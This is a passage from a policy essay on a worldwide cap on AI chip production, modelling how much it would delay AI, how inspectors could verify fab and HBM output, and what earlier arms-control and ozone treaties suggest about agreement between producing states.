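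The essay rejects limits on fabs in a brief note, on the grounds that the collateral damage would be "overwhelming". That word is too strong for a limit on HBM or CoWoS packaging, which would barely affect phones and cars. It is a fairer description of the effect on harmless uses of AI.

### Whether chip production decides much

David Manheim, who researches AI policy, argued in 2025 that policy on chip production matters less than people think, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If it advances very quickly, the outcome will depend on the chips and factories that already exist, because a factory planned today would open too late. If it advances slowly, computing power will go to whoever pays most for it, through trade, rental or smuggling, and the countries that gain most will be those that use AI well. He compared chips to oil, which he thought had benefited the countries that built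 industries with it more than the companies that extracted it.

Manheim was writing about where factories should be and whether the West could keep chips from China. His point about timing also applies to a worldwide production cap, but his point about trade mostly doesn't, because buyers can't trade chips that were never made.

Critics replied that Manheim had left out the cases in between, such as transformative AI being five or ten years away, in which chip policy has time to work. One critic estimated that controls adopted in 2025 could start to affect Chinese AI models in 2027 if they covered chips, and around 2030 if they covered chipmaking machines. Manheim agreed that export controls on chips probably matter, but called the wider question "very much unclear" and asked for more explicit models of how such policies would work. A simple model is possible for a production cap.

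### How much a production cap would slow AI

The world's stock of AI chips changes each year according to

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + N_t - R_t$$

where $S_t$ is the stock at the end of year $t$, $N_t$ the new chips added over the following year and $R_t$ the chips that owners retire in that year, all in H100-equivalents.

The calculation starts from the earlier estimate of about 50 million for the end of 2026, which adds a year's growth to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract retired chips, but few chips are old enough for this to matter yet. Chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI's notes on its methods. In the model, owners retire a fifth of the stock each year.

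Growth without a cap is hardest to predict, so the table gives two versions. In the fast one, the combined computing power of each year's new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, from about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are too weak to rule out chance. In the slow version, spending stays at its late-2026 level, which buys about 45 million H100-equivalents a year, and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year, in line with past improvement. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

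| End of | No cap, fast growth | No cap, slow growth | Replacement only | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 115 | 85 | 50 | 40 |
| 2028 | 280 | 127 | 50 | 32 |
| 2029 | 692 | 177 | 50 | 26 |
| 2030 | 1,726 | 241 | 50 | 20 |
| 2031 | 4,310 | 321 | 50 | 16 |

The fast version can't plausibly last five years. New chips in 2031 would provide almost 100 times as much computing power as those of 2026, and companies would have to spend about 26 times as much, even if the chips were better value for money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now close to 1 per cent of the world economy, so it would rise to about a quarter of the economy's present size. The truth probably lies between the two versions.

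The last column overstates how quickly the number of working chips would fall after a complete stop in manufacturing, because it was calculated as if new chips were as likely to wear out as old ones. Going by Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, if every chip lasted exactly five years, about 48 million of the 50 million would still be running at the end of 2028, two years after the stop, and about 30 million at the end of 2030. Most of the rest would wear out during 2031, although owners who couldn't buy replacements would presumably try to keep them going.

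#### Adding better algorithms

Even a fixed stock can produce more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the yearly improvement is a factor of $a$, the chips' effective computing power after $t$ years is

$$E_t = S_t \times a^t$$

The low rate is threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. The high rate, tenfold a year, is an assumption that allows for AI systems themselves speeding up the research. The table shows how many times larger effective computing power would be at the end of 2031 than at the end of 2026.

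| | Low rate (3× a year) | High rate (10× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, fast growth | 21,000 | 8.6 million |
| No cap, slow growth | 1,560 | 640,000 |
| Replacement only | 243 | 100,000 |
| Complete stop | 80 | 33,000 |

Much progress would therefore continue even if every factory closed. Even at the low rate, the remaining chips could do 80 times as much in 2031 as all the world's AI chips could in 2026.

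The large gap between the rows represents only a few years because growth is so fast. At the low rate, fast growth would reach 243 times the 2026 level in about 2.8 years, while a world that only replaced old chips would need five. The cap would have delayed AI by about 2.2 years.

| Delay by the end of 2031, in years | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement only, compared with fast growth | 2.2 | 1.4 |
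| Complete stop, compared with fast growth | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Replacement only, compared with slow growth | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Complete stop, compared with slow growth | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These estimates of the delay could be too low, because progress in algorithms depends partly on chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and some methods only work at large scale. The essay on slowing AI gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which would not have worked usefully on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2. If freezing the stock of chips cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to twofold, the delay compared with fast growth would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 years. On the other hand, the leading companies could spend the first year or so of a cap buying up other users' computing power, so the cap would slow them later than everyone else.

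A cap on production would therefore slow AI, probably by one to three years out of five, but would not come close to stopping it. Whether the delay is worth the lost benefits depends on how people use the extra time.

A research cap could apply to existing chips from its first day, and it would directly target improvements in algorithms. But it wouldn't stop the number of chips from growing. If the cap cut yearly algorithmic improvement to twofold while the stock of chips kept growing fast, effective computing power would still rise about 2,800-fold by 2031, more than ten times as much as with a frozen stock and threefold improvement. Only the ceiling on single training runs would keep that power out of the most capable systems, and regulators would have to enforce that ceiling everywhere.

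### Inspecting every data centre

Inspectors enforcing a use limit would have to watch every data centre large enough for a forbidden training run for as long as the limit lasted, whereas a production cap would require them to watch a small number of plants.

Limiting how chips are used would be fairly easy at first, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control any data centre they know about, if necessary by cutting its power. But they expect enforcement to cost more as dangerous training needs less computing, because more people could then break the rules.

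Better algorithms would quickly reduce the number of chips needed to train a given system. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes about 116,000 H100s running for 100 days at half their peak speed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after five years fewer than 500 H100s could train an equally capable system in the same time, and at a tenfold yearly rate one or two could. At the tenfold rate, neither inspectors in data centres nor a cap on new chips could keep such a system out of reach for long.

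Supporters of a production cap reply that a smaller stock of chips would make use limits easier to enforce. By 2031, inspectors would have to account for 50 million H100-equivalents with a cap, compared with 321 million without one, even if uncapped growth were slow. The number of sites would differ less, because data centres are getting bigger. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

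Much of the benefit could also come from tracking chips without capping them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if officials followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That would work however many chips the factories made, so a cap would serve mainly as insurance.

### Who would control the computing

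Some critics fear the controls more than they fear AI. An authority that could decide who may use the world's AI chips, and for what, would have great power over the economy and people's private lives. If governments created it while democracy was weakening in many countries, a future leader could use it to stay in power permanently.

These critics also reject the comparison with uranium that supporters of controls often make. Inspectors can check that a power company uses uranium only to make electricity without watching the people who use the electricity. But AI chips are general-purpose tools, so inspectors looking for a forbidden training run might have to examine everybody's work. The critics know of no technique that would pick out only the dangerous uses. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful, citing cryptographic methods that would let a company prove what training it had done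 without revealing private details. Nobody has yet tried these methods across a whole industry.

The worry about surveillance applies much more to use limits than to production caps, because an inspector in a chip-packaging plant learns nothing about what people later ask an AI system to do. But a cap would concentrate power in another way, by making existing chips more valuable and protecting their owners from new competitors. The five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing would benefit most, unless governments made them share that computing.

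Power over computing is also becoming more concentrated even without a limit on chip manufacture. The same five companies owned 63 per cent at the start of 2024. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing and expand a third faster than everyone else each year. Within five years they would use about 80 per cent of it. A research cap would work against this trend because it would hold back the largest companies first. The essay counts that as a drawback for some risks, since more companies would then have systems close to the most advanced.

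### When the limit ends

A temporary limit could lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends. If governments banned large training runs for two years, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems than before. AI policy researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a pause like this gains time when it is least useful. Safety researchers can do their best work shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when they can experiment on systems similar to the ones they fear. An early pause would not lengthen that period, and could shorten it if AI progress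 was still catching up after the pause when the period began.

The essay proposes a limit that begins before this period, lasts through it and rises gradually, so that AI keeps advancing but more slowly. The overhang would still grow if chips and algorithms improved faster than the limit rose. A large overhang makes cheating cheaper, and also more tempting because a company or country that broke the rules could make a bigger jump. According to the essay, governments might eventually have to let AI advance faster or restrict the inputs, for example by preventing companies from building more fabs, which would probably be very costly.

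A production cap has an advantage here. The next table uses the same model to show the increase in developers' effective computing power after a two-year ban on large training runs.

| Chip production during the ban | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 50× | 560× |
| Slow growth | 23× | 250× |
| Replacement only | 9× | 100× |

If algorithms improved threefold, limiting production as well would make the jump less than half as large as under slow growth, and less than a fifth as large as under fast growth. The actual jump could be smaller than shown in every row, because a long ban might reduce demand for chips and so slow investment in better ones. Customers would also be using most of the chips, and companies would need time to move them to training. In mid-2026, demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*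 (2026).

Computing power would grow more slowly after the end of a production cap than after the end of a limit on use, because new chips would arrive only as fast as factories could make them. The speed would depend on what the cap had covered. If it limited only the number of finished chips, companies could keep building memory plants and packaging lines while it lasted, then produce far more chips within months of its end. If it also limited the plants and their machines, the industry would need years to catch up.

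## Whether secret production could be detected

A government that limits its own chip factories needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. A cheating state could make more chips than it reports at a plant that inspectors visit, build a plant they don't know about, or hide chips it made before the agreement began. Most researchers who have studied this think inspectors could find secret production but might never find all the old chips.

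### What inspectors would count

The parts of an AI chip pass through several plants, usually owned by different companies, so inspectors could count the same output at more than one plant. They would start with the machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most chips it could make. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80 per cent of the time and exposes each wafer 14 times. It can then process about 6,000 wafers a month, so a plant with ten such machines can't make more than about 60,000 wafers a month.

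Inspectors would count the wafers entering the logic fab and the good dies leaving it. At the memory plants, they would count HBM stacks and note which packaging plant received them. At the packaging plant, they would count the dies and stacks that arrive and the finished chips that leave. Finished chips are the easiest to follow because each can carry a serial number that inspectors check again at the data centre. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep even a broken chip on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

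Two papers by MIRI researchers differ on how ready these methods are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives fab inspection only a medium rating, meaning that making it work in practice would take significant effort. The lower rating seems more realistic, since no international inspectorate is known to have audited the output of a leading fab.

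### A ledger with one wrong number

An invented example shows how the counts check one another. All the chips are of the B200 type, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks each. As in the earlier example, the fab reports 37 good dies per wafer (a yield of 60 per cent), and the packaging plant reports that 80 per cent of its packages work. The companies submit these figures for one quarter:

| Count | Reported by | Quantity | Finished chips this implies |
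|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers finished | Logic fab | 10,000 | 148,000 |
| Good dies delivered | Logic fab | 370,000 | 148,000 |
| HBM stacks delivered | Memory makers | 1,720,000 | 172,000 |
| Chips finished | Packaging plant | 148,000 | 148,000 |
| Chips received | Data centres | 148,000 | 148,000 |

The HBM figure is too high for 148,000 finished chips. To finish that many, the plant had to assemble 185,000 packages, which needed 1.48 million stacks. The memory makers delivered 240,000 more stacks than that, enough for another 24,000 finished chips. Those chips would have the computing power of about 60,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in a little over six months.

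The explanation may be innocent. The plant may have stored the extra stacks or damaged more than usual. Inspectors could check by counting the stacks in the storeroom and the scrap. If the stacks were in neither place, inspectors would look for the 60,000 dies that the missing chips needed. Either the fab made about 1,600 wafers that it didn't report, or its yield was 69 per cent instead of 60.

Inspectors who counted only wafers would have missed the problem, because 69 per cent is a believable yield. Yield is the least reliable figure in the records, because the company knows far more about it than any inspector does. The count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is useful because it comes from other companies, often in another country, which would have to falsify their own records to support the lie.

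Counts would never match exactly, so inspectors would have to allow for ordinary losses. If the world made 18 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors accepted a 2 per cent error, they could miss 360,000 a year. They could demand much greater accuracy for finished chips with serial numbers than for dies. They would depend on the logic fab's figures for the few AI chips that work without HBM.

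### Secret factories

Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, who think it would be "very difficult" to build a second supply chain in secret. The builders would need machines that few companies sell and experts from a small group whose movements other governments could follow. Satellites can also detect the construction of a large plant. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a hidden plant could not produce frontier AI chips today and expect this to remain true in the coming years.

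A smaller secret fab could become useful if dangerous AI needed fewer chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about the longer term, because very capable AI systems might help a state find other ways to make chips.

Barnett and colleagues go further and claim that rival states could verify a complete halt in the production of new AI chips "with ease". They consider two of the necessary methods ready now: spotting new fabs, and confirming from satellite images and electricity use that a fab has shut down. This is convincing for an idle plant, but less so for a logic fab that stops making AI chips and keeps making phone chips, because satellite images can't show which dies are on the wafers. A cap would be harder to verify than a halt because the HBM and packaging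 lines would also keep running, and inspectors would have to measure their output.

### Chips made before the agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden existing chips would fail before the monitoring of fabs did. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the Epoch AI count they use, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If the same share of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that exist at the end of 2026 is missing, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents are now unaccounted for.

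Investigators may also know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of data centres located 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that US export filings record how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are still on site. Scher and Thiergart add that a lost chip is hard to find because it is hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance.

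The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size:

| Size in H100-equivalents | If nobody tries to hide it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Difficult to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | Much harder to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
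| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | Harder still |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data. In that analysis, a computer program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figures for deliberately hidden sites are even less certain, because few people have studied them. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone discovered a violation.

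Inspectors could verify a cap on new chips even if a country hid old ones, but the hidden chips would make the cap less effective because they would give that country a head start if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Their draft agreement would give each country 120 days to find and register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If inspectors tracked all new production, a cheating state could not replace its hidden chips, and most of them would wear out within about five years.

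### Phone chips, trade secrets and military orders

About nine-tenths of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers in 2025 were used for products other than the big US designers' AI chips. If TSMC had secretly put AI dies on 1 per cent of those wafers, it could have made about 450,000 chips, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Inspectors in the fab might overlook a 1 per cent change. But the extra chips would have needed nearly 5 per cent of all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold that year, which would probably show up in memory makers' records.

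Inspectors could also tell most dies apart by size, since an AI die is about eight times as large as a phone processor. But Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its appearance. For unfamiliar designs, inspectors would have to test samples or see part of the design.

Chip companies would resist inspections, because yields, manufacturing methods and designs are among their most valuable secrets. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to confirm compliance. In a fab, inspectors could count the dies leaving each stage without watching the process. Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country check chip designs under strict security.

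Governments would have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. A Chinese inspector in a Taiwanese fab might learn how to copy it, and an American inspector in a Chinese fab might learn which suppliers the United States could sanction next. Taiwan's disputed legal status would make it even harder to arrange access to its fabs.

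Armed forces and intelligence agencies would also object to showing foreigners their computers. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections at sensitive data centres, but accept that other countries might find this unfair. A production cap allows a simpler compromise, in which inspectors could count military chips as they left the packaging plant but not follow them further. If each country had a fixed military allowance, its rivals would at least know the maximum number of new chips that inspectors weren't tracking.

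### China's supply chain

Cross-checks are most convincing when the companies answer to different governments. China is trying to build a supply chain in which SMIC makes the logic dies and CXMT makes the HBM. If it succeeds, Beijing would have power over every company that contributed to the ledger, so foreign governments would have little reason to trust the figures unless their own inspectors had seen the plants.

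Counting chipmaking machines would help less in China than it does in Taiwan. SMIC's older lithography machines also make ordinary chips, so the number of machines is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Beijing's push for domestic tools will also make foreign sales records less complete. But the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, so foreign suppliers know a good deal about what its fabs contain.

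The earlier estimate of China's output, based on its wafer capacity, ranged from 300,000 to 2.2 million AI chips a year. Each chip counts as 0.8 of an H100, so the gap is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. The United States might tolerate that much uncertainty while the rest of the world makes more than ten times that many H100-equivalents, but the uncertainty would become harder to accept as Chinese production grew.

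The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control can work for AI. NIPP (2026) argues that "count-and-cap verification logic" suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over the industries behind it. The institute also believes that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. This objection to counting applies better to AI models than to chips. But if NIPP is right about China's motives, the United States would be unwise to cut production before inspectors had entered Chinese plants.

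### What earlier treaties allowed inspectors to do

The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. For 13 years, each country could station inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other. Scher and colleagues report that the inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plant. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, continued to make a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. Inspectors at a fab that makes both phone and AI chips would similarly have to tell permitted products from banned ones. Checking shipments at the gate would protect the fab's secrets by keeping inspectors outside, but chips are so small that inspectors would have to count the contents of sealed boxes instead of weighing trucks.

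Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members had to declare every plant that had produced chemical weapons. They declared 97, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also inspects ordinary chemical factories. Inspectors tour the site, agree a plan, examine the equipment and check the records. The inspections are more demanding where the chemicals are more dangerous. They are probably the closest precedent for inspecting a chip fab, since these factories also have commercial secrets and mostly make legal products. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none is known to have used this power.

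Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel to the chip ledger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares each plant's records with its own measurements to see whether any material is missing. It monitors more than 700 declared sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 numbered seals that reveal tampering. In its models, the agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

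Both inspectorates have been weak at detecting undeclared activity. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and the agency gained wider access rights only after the programme was discovered. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete. These cases support Koopmanschap and Barten's view that hidden stocks would be a harder problem than declared factories.

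### How much detection is enough

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Let $p$ be the chance that they detect a violation in time, $R$ what the cheating state would lose if others responded, and $G$ what it would gain by getting away with it. The state does better to comply if

$$p \times R > G$$

Gan, an economist, gives illustrative numbers for an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. A country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly breaks the agreement and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other country catches it in time and resumes the race. The gain from cheating is therefore 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and the loss from being caught is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. The condition is

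$$p \times 2.2 > 0.7, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.32$$

A chance of detection of about one in three would be enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that thought one success could be catastrophic would want a chance closer to the IAEA's 90 per cent. The chance needed also depends heavily on how much a state would gain by cheating successfully. If the gain were 10 points instead of 3.2, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83 per cent.

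Inspectors have to detect secret production early enough for other states to respond. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement is more stable when the first state to break it can't build a large lead before others react. Secret chip production is slow, which gives inspectors more chances to find it. If each quarterly check independently had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the extra chips, a state that cheated for a year would have a 34 per cent chance of being caught.

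The threat to respond must also be believable. It is believable in Gan's example because the other country gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming the race and only 0.6 by waiting. Under a production cap, a country that responded by making more chips would wait months for them to leave the factory. It could withhold machines, spare parts or memory sooner, but that would do much less harm to a country with its own supply chain.

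Gan also finds that a pause in AI development becomes harder to enforce if computing power keeps growing. In the model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret if it begins when the pause does, but less than six months if it begins two years later. Monitoring therefore has to work faster and costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, this point comes after 11 months. Gan doesn't model a cap on chip production, but a cap would slow the growth in computing power and so should give inspectors more time to catch a country that broke the pause.

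## Whether producing states would agree, and what a summit would have to settle

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI was part of their talks. Neither government has reported discussing how many AI chips the world should make. A summit on production would have to start with basic questions, such as who attends, what to count and who gives up what.

### What leaders discussed in 2026

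Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to support each other as hosts of that year's G20 summit in Miami and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with making talks on AI more practical. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were still watching semiconductors, among other issues.

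When Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthrough (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House did not say when the incident channel would start or what would count as an incident, according to a Greek trade report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

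Even this channel needs a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

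Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting (CNA). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, 2026). The understanding does not appear in any written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

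On the day of the meeting, Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that a day later he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. On chips, he discussed only whether to sell older ones to China. He said the Chinese would "make them themselves" if the United States refused. An economist quoted by NDTV thought Beijing's main aim at the meeting was to stop Washington from adding more export controls.

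#### The G20

All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of American guidelines, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. The guidelines recommend that governments regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it and consider the cost of delaying new products, according to Business Standard. They aren't binding, but a production cap would need an international inspectorate, and a government that opposed the inspectorate could point out that every G20 member had already endorsed advice against new AI regulators.

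G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles at their summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). The American hosts have cut 16 working groups to four tracks, and the published agenda covers deregulation, energy and new technology (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). It does not include a limit on chips. The hosts expect delegations from 34 countries but have not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank (Cotidianul, *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale*, 2026). Trump and Xi should meet there for the fourth time this year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

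#### Calls from inside the industry

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. At the United Nations in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for international cooperation and said his own company would slow development, according to The Indian Express. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that AI researchers need to leave their "default path" if people are to stay in control. The Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

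These people want to slow AI development, and a cap on chips is only one way to do that. Bharath Reddy, writing in the same newspaper, thinks the two governments could realistically cooperate on incident warnings, shared testing methods and checks on who may use the most capable models, none of which would limit chip manufacturing.

### Two treaties that limited production

#### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a cost that worried all three governments. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that they scrap 66 ships between them, 30 of them American, and he named the ships. Few people had known of the plan, so no government had time to start building extra ships to bargain with.

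The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 gave each country a total tonnage for its battleships and similar large warships:

| Country | Tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The signatories also agreed to stop building such ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States gave up the most, although it could have outbuilt all the others. The signatories needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats can see.

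The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have. Navies soon built cruisers up to the size limit. The three largest naval powers closed this gap in 1930, but by then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a national humiliation. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the treaty two years later.

Japan resented the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited its capital ship tonnage to 60 per cent of America's. If China accepted a cap that fixed its share of AI chip production at today's level of about 5 per cent, it would probably want to leave the agreement once its factories could produce more.

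#### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with a freeze at 1986 levels and a plan to halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it several times, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

Several of the Montreal Protocol's rules would suit chips. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by the damage it does, so a company can't escape the limit by switching to a more harmful chemical. They limit both production and consumption, which they define as production plus imports minus exports. The protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members also stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, so a country that stayed outside to sell them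 lost most of its market.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on CFCs, and from 1991 a fund paid for their switch to substitutes. China joined the treaty that year and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay about $150 million to close China's CFC plants and $82 million to close India's.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol has been rare but serious. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was still making a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Air sampling would not expose secret chip production, because it would leave no trace in the air.

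The Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because chemical companies had other products to sell. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits on them in 1986, partly because it expected to make money from substitutes. Neither Nvidia nor its customers have a comparable substitute for AI chips. The limits also protected people in every country from a danger that scientists could measure, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

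### Who would have to attend

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control steps in chipmaking that other countries could not soon replicate. Any agreement among them would eventually have to include China, which is building its own supply chain. All six belong to the World Trade Organization (Taiwan as a separate customs territory), but it has more than 160 members and normally decides by consensus. Smaller forums each leave out at least one of the six. The G20 does not include Taiwan, and the Netherlands is not a member in its own right. APEC includes Taiwan but not the Netherlands, and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, leaves out China.

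Scher and colleagues chose a two-member council to keep decisions quick, and might later add states with particular influence over AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced that draft, also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants. Both would need to take part from the start in a limit on production.

None of the six governments is likely to sign a cap today. The Dutch and Japanese would probably be easiest to persuade, because their companies could still sell machines and materials for other kinds of chips. South Korea would want payment for lost memory sales. Taiwan would want its share of production protected, along with some assurance about its security.

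The United States and China would be the hardest to satisfy. Washington would want inspectors in Chinese plants before it accepted a cut, and Beijing would want an end to export controls and room for its share to grow. American politics makes it harder for Washington to concede on controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats, who take over Congress in January, want stricter controls on the best chips.

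### How Taiwan could take part

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects when international bodies treat it as a state, so Xi Jinping would probably not attend a summit that invited Taiwan's president. But most of the world's advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, and a summit that excluded it would be limiting their output without consulting the government that would have to enforce the limit.

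MIRI offers nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's reactors under an agreement with Taipei and Washington. Beijing has tolerated this because it does not want nuclear weapons in Taiwan.

The arrangement worked largely because Taiwan depended on the United States. In the 1970s and again in 1988, American officials pressed Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a nuclear bomb. In 1988 they acted on information from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had fled to the United States. The United States has similar influence over TSMC.

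Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency without having a vote on the agency's rules. This is a small concession because its nuclear programme is small. Accepting the same terms for chipmaking, its largest industry, would be a much greater one, especially if China had a veto over the rules.

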